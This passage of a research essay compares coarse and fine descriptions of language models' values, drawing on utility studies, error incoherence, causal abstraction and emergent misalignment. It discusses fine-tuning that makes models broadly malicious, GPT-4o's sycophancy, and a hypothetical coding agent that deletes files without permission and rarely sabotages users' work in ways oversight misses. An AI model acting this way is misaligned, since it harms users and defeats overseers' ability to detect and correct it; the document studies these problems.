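Mazeika and colleagues also replaced the separate utilities for different amounts of the same good with a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, so two numbers, a and b, give the utility of any amount N. They used these curves to calculate exchange rates, and claimed that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's. The curves often fit closely, but the researchers fitted them to utilities they had already estimated and dropped any good whose curve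 fit badly. A stricter test would fit the curve to some amounts and use it to predict choices about others.

The coarsest description comes from politics. Mazeika and colleagues measured preferences over 150 policy proposals, both for language models and for American politicians impersonated by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. A single dimension running roughly from left to right accounted for 74.0% of the variation, and a second for 8.8%. This suggests that one number could replace most of the 150 preference measurements. However, the variation includes large differences between politicians, while most of the models sat close together, so this dimension may explain little about how the models differ from one another. The impersonations might also be more consistently partisan than the politicians themselves. And accounting for variation in data already collected is weaker evidence of predictability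 than correctly predicting a new choice.

### Choosing "A" when nothing else decides

Mazeika and colleagues also found regularities that a single utility for each outcome doesn't capture. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When the sum was $10,000 it always took the money, and at $1,000 it always took the car. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. They averaged over both orders, which turned "always A" into an even split and markedly improved accuracy on held-out pairs for a wide range of models.

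Their interpretation is plausible, since the habit appears where the utilities are close and disappears when one option is clearly better. But averaging also removes a predictable part of what the model writes. Someone who used only the utilities would give even odds on GPT-4o's answer to the $3,000 question and need a full bit to record it. Someone who also used the rule "if the options are about equally good, it answers A" could predict the answer almost every time. This rule is an if-then pattern like those of the children at the camp.

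Few people would call a preference for the letter "A" a value. Including this preference, or ChatGPT's tendency to use the word "goblin", can make a description of a model more accurate, but people asking about the model's values don't want to know about such habits. So we can't define a model's values simply as whatever best predicts its answers. We also have to decide which answers, or which features of them, a description of values should predict.

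### When the question changes

Utilities that held for only one wording would be of little use, so Mazeika and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with reworded questions, and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B". They also put the questions after long extracts from software engineering tasks. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions, and those of a few sampled outcomes hardly changed as the extracts grew longer.

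Individual outcomes can shift even when the correlation across all 500 is strong. If two versions had the same spread of utilities and a correlation of 0.95, the typical outcome would shift by about a third of a standard deviation, which is enough to reverse many close choices. The overall ranking would then still describe the model robustly, but its choice between two particular outcomes might depend on the wording.

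Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?*, asked several models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. The answers were fairly consistent across paraphrases, translations and different questions on the same topic, though more so on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. This suggests that describing a model by its view on a topic may work well for some topics and poorly for others, in which case no single level of description would suit the whole model.

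Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more sceptical. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they examined claims that a language model shares the values of a particular culture, and found that the results changed greatly with the format of the questions. They also found that a model that resembled a culture on some dimensions often didn't resemble it on others held back from the comparison. These results are direct evidence against one kind of coarse description, but not evidence for a finer one, because a change of format that alters the overall result must also alter some of the individual answers.

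A bigger change is to let the model answer freely. Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the one with the highest utility. The largest models did so a little over 60% of the time. We can't compare this directly with the 92% for pairs, because an open question has more possible answers, so guessing would be right much less than half the time. The result shows that preferences measured in one format carry over to another, though far from perfectly. For the coding agent, the change is bigger still, because we need to predict what it does with a user's files from what it says it prefers.

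### One agent or many?

Instability of this kind might mean that there are no values to describe. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have dispositions to act that are stable enough to count as beliefs and desires. They argue that the models have internal representations of the world, but leave the question about dispositions open. They think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to the models, because if a slight change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

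They suggest two possible replies, which describe the model at a finer or a coarser grain. According to the first, each conversation creates a separate agent. The one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while another started the next day may want only to write a good poem. This makes the behaviour within each conversation easier to explain. But a value, understood as a lasting disposition, would last only as long as the conversation, and value drift between two versions of the model would have no meaning, except perhaps as a change in which agents the model tends to produce.

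The other reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. The model might say different things to different people because it is telling them what they want to hear. This would justify a very coarse description, but only if the description predicts something. If we decide what pleased a user only after seeing the model's answer, "it wants to please" will fit any answer. We could test the description by writing down in advance what each user would like to hear, then checking how often the model says it in conversations we haven't yet looked at. The description would probably have done well on this test with OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

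Coding agents seem to provide better evidence of stable dispositions, since they break a job into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. But they point out that the user supplies the goal, that current agents usually start each session without memories of the last, and that training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all influence their behaviour at once. An agent's apparent goals might therefore be a patchwork. If so, a detailed list of separate habits would predict its behaviour better than any single goal, because there would be no more general pattern to find. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models' behaviour is across many different prompts, which is needed to decide between these descriptions.

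### Consistent and random errors

Even the best description will fail to predict behaviour that is random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is of this kind. They give a model the same task many times and divide its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over the model's attempts, so it measures how consistently wrong the model is. Variance measures how much the attempts differ from one another. The ratio of variance to total error, called error-incoherence, ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

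Suppose the coding agent should always ask before a certain deletion, but asks with probability p. If each failure counts as an error of 1, the average error is 1 − p. The bias term is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to average error is p. Failures look like accidents when the agent asks 98% of the time (a ratio of 0.98), and like a policy of not asking when it asks 2% of the time (a ratio of 0.02).

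The ratio depends on how finely we group decisions. Suppose an agent always asks about files, never asks about the network, and meets both equally often. If we measure each kind of decision separately, the error is all bias and the ratio is 0. If we group them together as "requests for permission", the agent seems to choose at random, asking half the time, and the ratio is 0.5. Jones would dismiss this variation as noise, but Brown could predict every decision by checking whether it involved files or the network.

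Hägele and colleagues largely avoid this problem by holding the task fixed and, in most experiments, taking at least 30 samples for each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But on the same question, long attempts were still substantially more incoherent than short ones, though about equally accurate.

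The effect of a model's size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. As the models grew, the random share of error fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that minimizes a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, which they interpret to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

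This limits what a description of values can predict at any level of detail. If an agent's failures on long tasks really are random, a finer description might give a better estimate of how often they happen, but it won't let us predict which deletion will go wrong. Averaging several attempts reduced the random part of the error in one test with o4-mini, but as Hägele and colleagues note, an agent acting in the world often can't undo one attempt before making another.

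Models' choices may be more predictable than the figures suggest, though. On the exam questions, the prompt for each attempt included a different random selection of worked examples. If a model responds to those examples in a regular way, a finer description that took them into account could predict part of what the study counts as variance. The study also measured errors against correct answers and other set targets, so it did not test whether a description of a model's values, coarse or fine, could predict what the model did.

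Models can also fail consistently. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks were well specified, and warn that consistent errors could dominate where the objective is wrong. GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI blamed partly on its reward signals, was probably an error of this kind, and a short description captured it well.

### Failing to use an ability

A model may also fall short because it doesn't make full use of its abilities, even if it makes no random error and has no other goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given. This differs from MEG, a measure of how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour.

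Everitt and colleagues separate effort from ability by testing a model on parts of a task and using the results to estimate how well it could do on the whole. If a model could score 80 by fully using the abilities it showed on the parts, but scores only 65, the shortfall counts against its goal-directedness. A weaker model that scores 65 when that is the best it could do counts as fully goal-directed. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic this way on four main tasks, which involved gathering information, thinking carefully and carrying out plans. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate it made only a moderate difference.

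That consistency is some evidence for a broad trait, something like "does its best at what it is asked to do". If the consistency holds up, knowing how hard a model tries at one task would help predict how hard it tries at another. A finer description, such as "plans carefully but gathers too little information", might still predict effort better. To compare the two descriptions, we would have to use each to predict the model's effort on a task that wasn't used to fit either one. The study was designed to measure the trait, not to make this comparison.

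It also concerns goals that someone else supplies. A coding agent could put full effort into every assigned task and still delete files without asking, or it could work hard because doing so served some other goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the similar point that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems grow more capable, since behaving well may be useful to a system with the wrong aims.

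### Putting two grains to the test

None of these studies compares how well coarse and fine descriptions of the same language model's values predict behaviour that wasn't used to fit them. We therefore can't tell from these studies which level of detail predicts best, or whether any level predicts much better than the others. They do show that a fairly fine description can predict well in a narrow format, and that some coarse descriptions fail when the format or topic changes.

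The comparison would be easy to set up. With Mazeika and colleagues' data, for example, we could test how well 500 separate utilities, a handful of broad concerns, and utilities that vary with the wording each predict the same held-out answers. We could score each description by the number of bits needed to record those answers using its predictions.

The description that best predicts new decisions is not always the shortest one. An extra rate estimated from n decisions will be slightly off, which adds about 0.72/n bits on average to the encoding of each new decision. Giving the coding agent separate rates for documents and temporary files saved a little under 0.0005 bits per decision, so the finer description would start to predict new decisions better once n passed about 1,500. It needed about 15,000 decisions to become shorter under the two-part code, because that code also counts the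 extra bits used while the rate was being learned. Adding up 0.72/n over every decision so far gives about ½ log₂ n bits, which is the length the code adds for an extra rate. Prediction and compression can therefore favour different grains on the same record, even though the proposal to let behaviour choose the grain relies on both.

The result would also depend on which behaviour we held out. If the new decisions were further deletions and network requests, the fine description of the coding agent would predict them better, given enough data. But if they were about spending money, which the agent had never done before, the fine description would have no rate for them. The best guess might then be the overall rate of 94%, or slightly lower to allow for the difference between the two rates we know. A broad description is most useful in situations nobody has yet observed, provided the agent's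 habits have something in common.

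## Do a model's internals favour one level?

An agent's behaviour so far may not show whether its separate habits have anything in common, but its internals might. Two coding agents could ask for permission in the same situations but work differently. One might compare every action with a single record of what the user has authorized, while the other applies separate rules for files and the network. If values are structures inside a system, as Fodor thought beliefs were, "stays within its authorization" would correctly describe the first agent's values but not the second's.

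Such structures are easier to look for in a neural network than in a brain, because researchers can read and change every number in a network while it runs. Causal abstraction uses this access to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a mapping between the network and a simple model of it, such that a change to the model has the same effect as the corresponding change to the network.

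### Swapping parts between two runs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One simple algorithm checks whether the objects in the first pair match (B₁), then whether those in the second pair match (B₂), and answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

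A small network can do the same task. If we write the four objects as x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, its first layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The units h₁ and h₂ are equal exactly when the first pair matches, so together they serve as B₁, although neither does alone. In the same way, h₃ and h₄ serve as B₂. Later layers compare the two pairs and produce the answer.

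To test this interpretation, we can copy part of one run into another. With the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the network answers no. With the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair doesn't match. If we copy h₁ and h₂ from the second run into the first, the algorithm predicts that the answer will change to yes, because now neither pair counts as matching. The network does change its answer, and it also agrees with the algorithm on every other swap of this kind. The general condition is

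τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change to the network. The function ω gives the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. We must get the same result whether we change the network and translate its resulting state, or make the corresponding change to the algorithm.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When Atticus Geiger and others trained a network on the pairs task, they found no sets of units that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They found both variables only after rotating the space of a layer's activations, which means replacing the individual units with weighted sums of them.

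### One rule or two

We could test the coding agent in a similar way. Suppose it asks for permission whenever an action goes beyond what the user has authorized, and that so far all such actions have been deletions or network requests. In the one-rule model, the network computes a variable V for whether the action is unauthorized, and the agent asks for permission when V is 1. In the two-rule model, it computes D for whether the action is an unauthorized deletion and N for whether it is an unauthorized network request, and the agent asks when either is 1. Both models predict the same behaviour in these cases.

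We would first use runs that involve only deletions to find the part of the network that determines whether the agent asks before deleting. Then we would take a run in which the agent is about to ask before making an unauthorized network request, and overwrite that part with its state from a run with an authorized deletion. If the part encodes V, its value changes from 1 to 0 and the agent should send the request without asking. If it encodes D, its value was already 0 and N is still 1, so the agent should still ask.

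This test is too easy to pass near the end of the network. Asking is the same output whichever rule produces it, so even an agent with two separate rules will have a late variable that amounts to "about to ask". A variable that represents authorization should appear earlier and also affect other behaviour, such as whether the agent later admits that it exceeded its instructions.

A network could also fit both models by computing D and N first and then combining them into a V that affects everything else. Causal abstractions can be stacked in this way because, as Englberger and Dhami (2025) note in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, an abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction of the original system. They also distinguish between merging low-level states that have the same effects and merging those that respond in the same way to their causes. Both criteria are reasonable,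 but they give different grains for this mechanism. The first lets us merge D and N, since unauthorized deletions and unauthorized network requests both lead the agent to ask, while the second keeps them apart because different situations bring them about.

Looking inside a model doesn't remove the need to trade accuracy against simplicity, because insisting on an exact match would favour very fine descriptions. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the algorithm for the pairs task except that it treats one mismatched pair as matching. An algorithm with that exception written into it fits perfectly, but under that description we couldn't say that the network made a mistake. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, perhaps because simple algorithms tend to predict better. We face the same choice with the coding agent, which fails to ask before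 2% of deletions. We can say that it sometimes misapplies a simple rule or that it follows a more detailed rule exactly.

### Any algorithm fits if the mapping is free

A more serious difficulty is that a flexible enough mapping will make almost any algorithm fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

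- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- No layer of the network loses any information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm.

This is because a complicated mapping can recover the input from a layer that still contains everything about it, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose a state that makes the network give that answer. The mapping then carries out the algorithm's computation, just as a codebook that lets someone read a game of chess into random dots supplies the game. The coding agent meets the last condition, because the one-rule and two-rule models predict the same behaviour. If the other conditions also hold, each model matches the agent's network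 perfectly under some mapping.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such mappings in practice, comparing mappings that treat sets of units as variables, linear mappings (essentially rotations), and non-linear mappings, which were themselves neural networks. They scored each mapping by the share of swaps after which the network gave the answer the algorithm predicted. On the pairs task, linear mappings did much worse in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers, which would suggest that the network no longer stored B₁ and B₂ there in a usable form. Non-linear mappings showed no such difference, and they scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

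The results for language models were similar. The task was to complete sentences. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Non-linear mappings perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest models after training, although those models never learned the task.

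However, the mapping scored low on test sentences containing names that the researchers had not used to fit it. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of reading the network.

One solution is to allow only linear mappings. This assumes that networks store each variable along certain directions in the space of their activations. A good deal of evidence supports this assumption. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, the state of a game and the truth of statements, and they know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables non-linearly. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the score for linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's own ability,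 as we would hope if the mappings were detecting something real. They find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did.

If the coding agent's neural network stored a single authorization variable non-linearly, a search that assumed linear storage might find only separate traces of it for files and for network access. We would then wrongly conclude that the agent had two rules.

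Another solution is to accept complicated mappings but penalise their complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network. One proposal was to measure a probe's description length. We could do the same for mappings, but then we would be using compression to choose between the mechanisms, and the result would again depend on the language we wrote the mapping in.

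### Explaining what the network will do next

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still think a network implements an algorithm whenever some suitable mapping exists, because the mapping would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. We have usually seen only a small sample of what a system does, so a good explanation should help us predict how it will handle new cases and how it will change with further training.

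Suppose a child can do the pairs task with shapes and faces. If she does it by comparing two relations, she should also be able to do it with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. If she can tell them apart but fails the task, we would conclude that she never had the general algorithm. Similarly, we learn little about a language model from a mapping that works only for the names it was fitted to.

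Geiger and colleagues add that the contrived mappings are hard to find, even with multi-layered networks. On the pairs task, this was true of only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried, for which every mapping scored about 50%. We therefore can't rely on that difficulty to rule out bad mappings, and testing on new cases is a better safeguard.

This gives us a practical test for the coding agent. After using deletions and network requests to locate a variable, we could check whether it also responds to unauthorized spending, and whether overwriting it changes how the agent handles money. If so, we have evidence for the coarse description before the agent has spent anything. But if both descriptions carry over to the cases we care about, the reply gives no reason to prefer one. And someone who wants to predict only deletions doesn't need a variable that also covers spending.

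### What changes when one habit changes

Geiger and colleagues' other concern is further training, which suggests a different way to find out which dispositions belong together. We can train a model to have one bad habit and see what else changes.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o (training the finished model further) on a small, specialized dataset of code with deliberate security flaws. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave stereotypically malicious answers to prompts that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have since produced it with other training data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

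Betley's team tested for it with eight main questions. Other researchers usually ask a second language model to judge whether each answer is both misaligned and coherent. The rate of such answers can be fairly low. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an open model called Olmo gave them 4.48% of the time after being fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

Training a model on insecure code also changed the advice it gave, which suggests that its habits about code and its habits about advice share something. That would support describing the model in coarse terms.

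The evidence would be stronger if the model could easily have learned the narrow habit but learned the broad one instead. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the two and found the broad one much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. This bears on which language to use for measuring description length. If general misbehaviour takes a smaller change to the network than bad financial advice alone, it has a shorter description in terms of the network's parameters, even if its English description is longer.

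Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution themselves by fine-tuning an open Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for varying the size of the training steps. A model with a narrow solution would have learned the financial data just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference of this kind between schedules. This is modest support, because the test used one model and one dataset, and the different schedules may all have led to the same solution.

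### Characters inside the model

A popular explanation is that the broad effect comes from a change of character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) says models pick up patterns of behaviour from their training data and can act like different "personas", some helpful and honest, others careless or misleading. Wang and colleagues looked for such personas with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into simpler features. They compared the activations before and after fine-tuning and found "misaligned persona" features that they could use to steer the model towards or away from misbehaviour.

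The character seems to have more than one part, though. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of them can make the models behave well again. But many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to make the original model misbehave when suppressed. If good and bad character were opposite ends of one scale, we would expect each feature to work about equally well in both directions.

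Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are a more direct way to find traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* explains that the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. Researchers collect the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, average each group, and subtract:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

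They can then monitor how far the model's activations lie along v, or add a multiple of v to make the trait stronger or weaker. Some researchers have computed ten such vectors for the Big Five personality traits, one for each end of each trait, and combined them to control several traits at once.

Narrow fine-tuning can move a model far along such a vector, which is good evidence that coarse traits are useful for describing it. But this doesn't show that coarse traits describe the model better than narrow ones, because the method starts from whatever description someone supplies and would probably also produce a vector for "asks before deleting files". To compare the two levels, we would have to test which vector better predicts what a new round of fine-tuning changes.

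Research from 2026 on an "assistant axis" concerns an even coarser property. The axis runs from the model's activity when it plays other characters to its activity in its default role as an assistant. We could use a model's position along it to detect that the model has slipped out of its usual role, but not to learn what the usual assistant does about deletions, which is what the developer and the critic were arguing about.

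### How far the change spreads

A change of character should affect everything the model does. Li and colleagues tested how evenly emergent misalignment spreads across 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, each of which a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt lay from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 scored the model's answers for evilness.

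The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less evil. Without fine-tuning, it was −0.07. These figures overstate the relationship for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. They also reported the layer with the best correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers.

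The bad habit spreads well beyond the training data but fades gradually with distance from it. This fits a middle level of description better than either extreme, but a gradual fade doesn't show where one value should end and another begin. The format of the data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

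Li and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with models that they had instead told to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation with distance was −0.75 for four fine-tuned models, −0.08 for the models told to be evil and +0.43 for those given examples. They conclude that emergent misalignment is different from taking on an evil persona. But the results varied widely between models. For Olmo, the correlation was about −0.65 after fine-tuning and −0.66 when it was told to be evil, so the two looked the same by this measure and the argument is less convincing for Olmo than for the other three models.

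Some of the effect may not involve bad character. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using the most upvoted answers for one version and the most downvoted for another. Both sets made the models more misaligned in general, though the downvoted answers did so more. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to make a model malicious, so a better explanation may be that almost any further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

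*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its experiments produced emergent misalignment, but differences in response length in the training data largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to reverse it almost immediately. With the lengths equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A lasting disposition should not depend so much on something as superficial as length. The study also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

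When Li and colleagues added just one or a few random tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the eight original questions, the spread in evilness scores averaged between 51 and 75 points out of 100, depending on the model. A direction fitted to each model's earlier answers predicted part of this variation, so it was not all noise, and describing these models only as "misaligned" would leave it out.

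### Do different networks converge?

The case for a coarse level would be stronger if separately trained networks all developed the same coarse variables, as we would expect if those variables were natural latents. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar convergence for knowledge in general. Their Platonic representation hypothesis says that as networks improve, they increasingly represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence came from comparing which items different networks represent as similar.

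But this is evidence about how networks represent things like pictures and sentences, not that they come to have the same values. Similarly, the studies that found variables for the truth of a statement do not show that a model values honesty, because it needs such a variable to lie deliberately as much as to be honest.

Research on emergent misalignment has produced a measurement closer to values. We can find the direction that separates a misaligned model's bad answers from its good ones, then compare it with the same direction in a model that became misaligned through different training. Soligo and colleagues found that such directions were mostly very similar, with cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. They concluded that different kinds of bad training lead to a shared representation of misalignment.

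Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied training data. The table shows the average similarity across layers for two base models.

| Training data compared | Base model | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
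| Risky financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The directions converge when the training data have a similar format, but mostly don't when the formats differ. This is a problem for the idea of a single variable for good or bad character. The failure to converge is more surprising because each comparison is between two versions of the same base model, whose directions should match more easily than those of separately trained networks.

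A shared variable should also work when researchers transfer it from one model to another. After Olmo was trained on bad medical advice, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the misalignment direction found in that version reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. A developer who treated "misaligned" as the same thing in both versions, and tried to correct the medical version with the other version's direction, would have more than tripled its rate of misaligned answers.

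## Is the level that predicts best the level that safety needs?

That developer would do harm by acting on a description that had seemed accurate. So far we have judged descriptions of an AI system's values by how well they predict or compress its behaviour, without considering how much harm an error causes. An overseer, meaning anyone who decides what the system may do, has to act on a description, and some errors lead to far worse decisions than others.

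### One act in ten thousand

Suppose our coding agent sabotages its user's work in about one of every 10,000 decisions, whenever a particular condition holds. The condition might be a certain combination of customer, project and stage of the work, and it takes 40 bits to state. One description of the agent leaves the condition out and lists each act of sabotage as an exception. A second description includes the condition, so it predicts every act of sabotage.

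Listing k acts among n decisions takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of n.

| Acts of sabotage | Decisions recorded | Bits to list the acts | Bits to state the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 13 | 40 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 28 | 40 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 42 | 40 |

The best code therefore encodes the first two acts as noise and includes a pattern only after the third. That is too late to prevent the damage if the first act destroyed a company's records.

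The code is slow because sabotage makes up so little of the record. In the same 10,000 decisions, the agent fails to ask for permission about 600 times, and recording those failures takes about 3,270 bits. The one act of sabotage adds 13 bits, or 0.4% of the total. But if an ordinary failure costs the user $10 on average and the sabotage costs $1 million, sabotage accounts for more than 99% of the harm. Dennett allowed that the choice between patterns may depend on how dangerous errors are, but the code doesn't take danger into account.

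We could try to fix this by weighting each error by the harm it does:

L(M) + Σ wᵢ × (−log₂ P(xᵢ | M))

Here xᵢ is the agent's i-th decision and wᵢ is the weight we give to failing to predict it. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary two-part code. If we weight a missed act of sabotage just over three times as heavily as other errors, listing the first act adds more than 40 bits, so the description with the condition has the lower total from the first act onward. That weight is very small given that the act did 100,000 times as much damage as an ordinary failure.

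Before the first act of sabotage, though, weighting errors more heavily makes no difference, because there are no errors to weight. Agents with and without the hidden condition have identical records so far, and the description without the condition is 40 bits shorter. A clean record of 10,000 decisions is not very reassuring either, because an agent that sabotages once in 10,000 decisions on average has a 37% chance of producing one. We would need about 30,000 clean decisions to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, and that conclusion would apply only to the mix of situations in the record.

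### Describing what a decision needs

Instead of correcting the code, an overseer could choose the coarsest description that still leads to the right decisions. Researchers have worked out a precise version of this idea in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Such a program often builds a model of its environment and plans with it. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that the model should be accurate only about what matters for planning. "Value" here means the future reward the program can expect, not a value in our sense.

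Planning of this kind repeats one calculation. A policy π gives the program's choice of action in each state, and a function v estimates the future reward from each state. The program looks one step ahead to improve the estimate:

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

The Bellman update adds the reward for taking an action to the estimated value of the next state, discounted because it comes later. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same answer under both models for every policy and function in the sets. A model can therefore be wrong about anything that never affects those answers, such as the colour of the walls in a maze.

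Grimm and colleagues prove that fewer models qualify as we add policies and functions, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. A model therefore needs more detail when it has to serve more uses. For example, in an environment with ten states and four actions where we already know the rewards, a full account of how actions lead from state to state contains 360 independent numbers. If a model has to be right for five independent functions under four independent policies, at most 200 of those numbers remain free. With ten independent functions under the same policies, none do.

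Grimm and colleagues also show that the model that makes the observed data most probable may not be value equivalent, even when another model of the same size would be. A limited model will make some errors, and fitting it to the data doesn't account for which errors affect planning. In experiments with a maze of four rooms and a catching game, they limited the models' capacity and found that plans based on value-equivalent models did better throughout than plans based on models fitted to the data, especially when the limits were tight.

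We can apply the idea to oversight by treating the coding agent as the environment and the overseer as the planner. Suppose the overseer can have every decision of a given kind reviewed for $1 each, and that review prevents any harm. As before, the agent fails to ask in 2% of decisions about files and 10% of decisions about the network, or 6% overall if the two are equally common. Whether the overseer needs both rates depends on how much an unreviewed failure costs.

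| Cost of a failure | Best choice, knowing both rates | Best choice, knowing only the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Review neither | Review neither |
| $20 | Review the network only | Review both |
| $100 | Review both | Review both |

The finer description leads to a better choice only when a failure costs between $10 and $50. Once the overseer knows the rates well enough, more records of the same behaviour make no difference. Under the two-part code, by contrast, the best grain changed from coarse to fine when the record grew from 100 decisions to 1,000.

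A difference in harm also doesn't always require a finer description of the agent. Suppose that losing a document costs $1,000 and losing a temporary file costs ten cents. The overseer should review only the documents, and can reach that decision using a 2% failure rate for both, even though the true rates are 1.5% for documents and 2.5% for temporary files. Using the separate rate for documents would change the decision only if losing one cost between about $50 and $67. Safety can therefore need less detail than prediction as well as more.

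This approach makes the right grain depend on someone's purposes. A student with a folder of drafts and a hospital with a folder of patient records might need different descriptions of the same agent, and neither would be mistaken. This gives up the original hope that the agent's behaviour would determine the grain. But once we specify how bad each outcome would be and which actions are available, it is a matter of fact which descriptions lead to good decisions. The developer and the critic could still disagree about how much harm a lost file does and who suffers it, but they can argue about that openly. They could not avoid the disagreement by looking for a description that suits every possible purpose, because only a complete model of the agent would do that.

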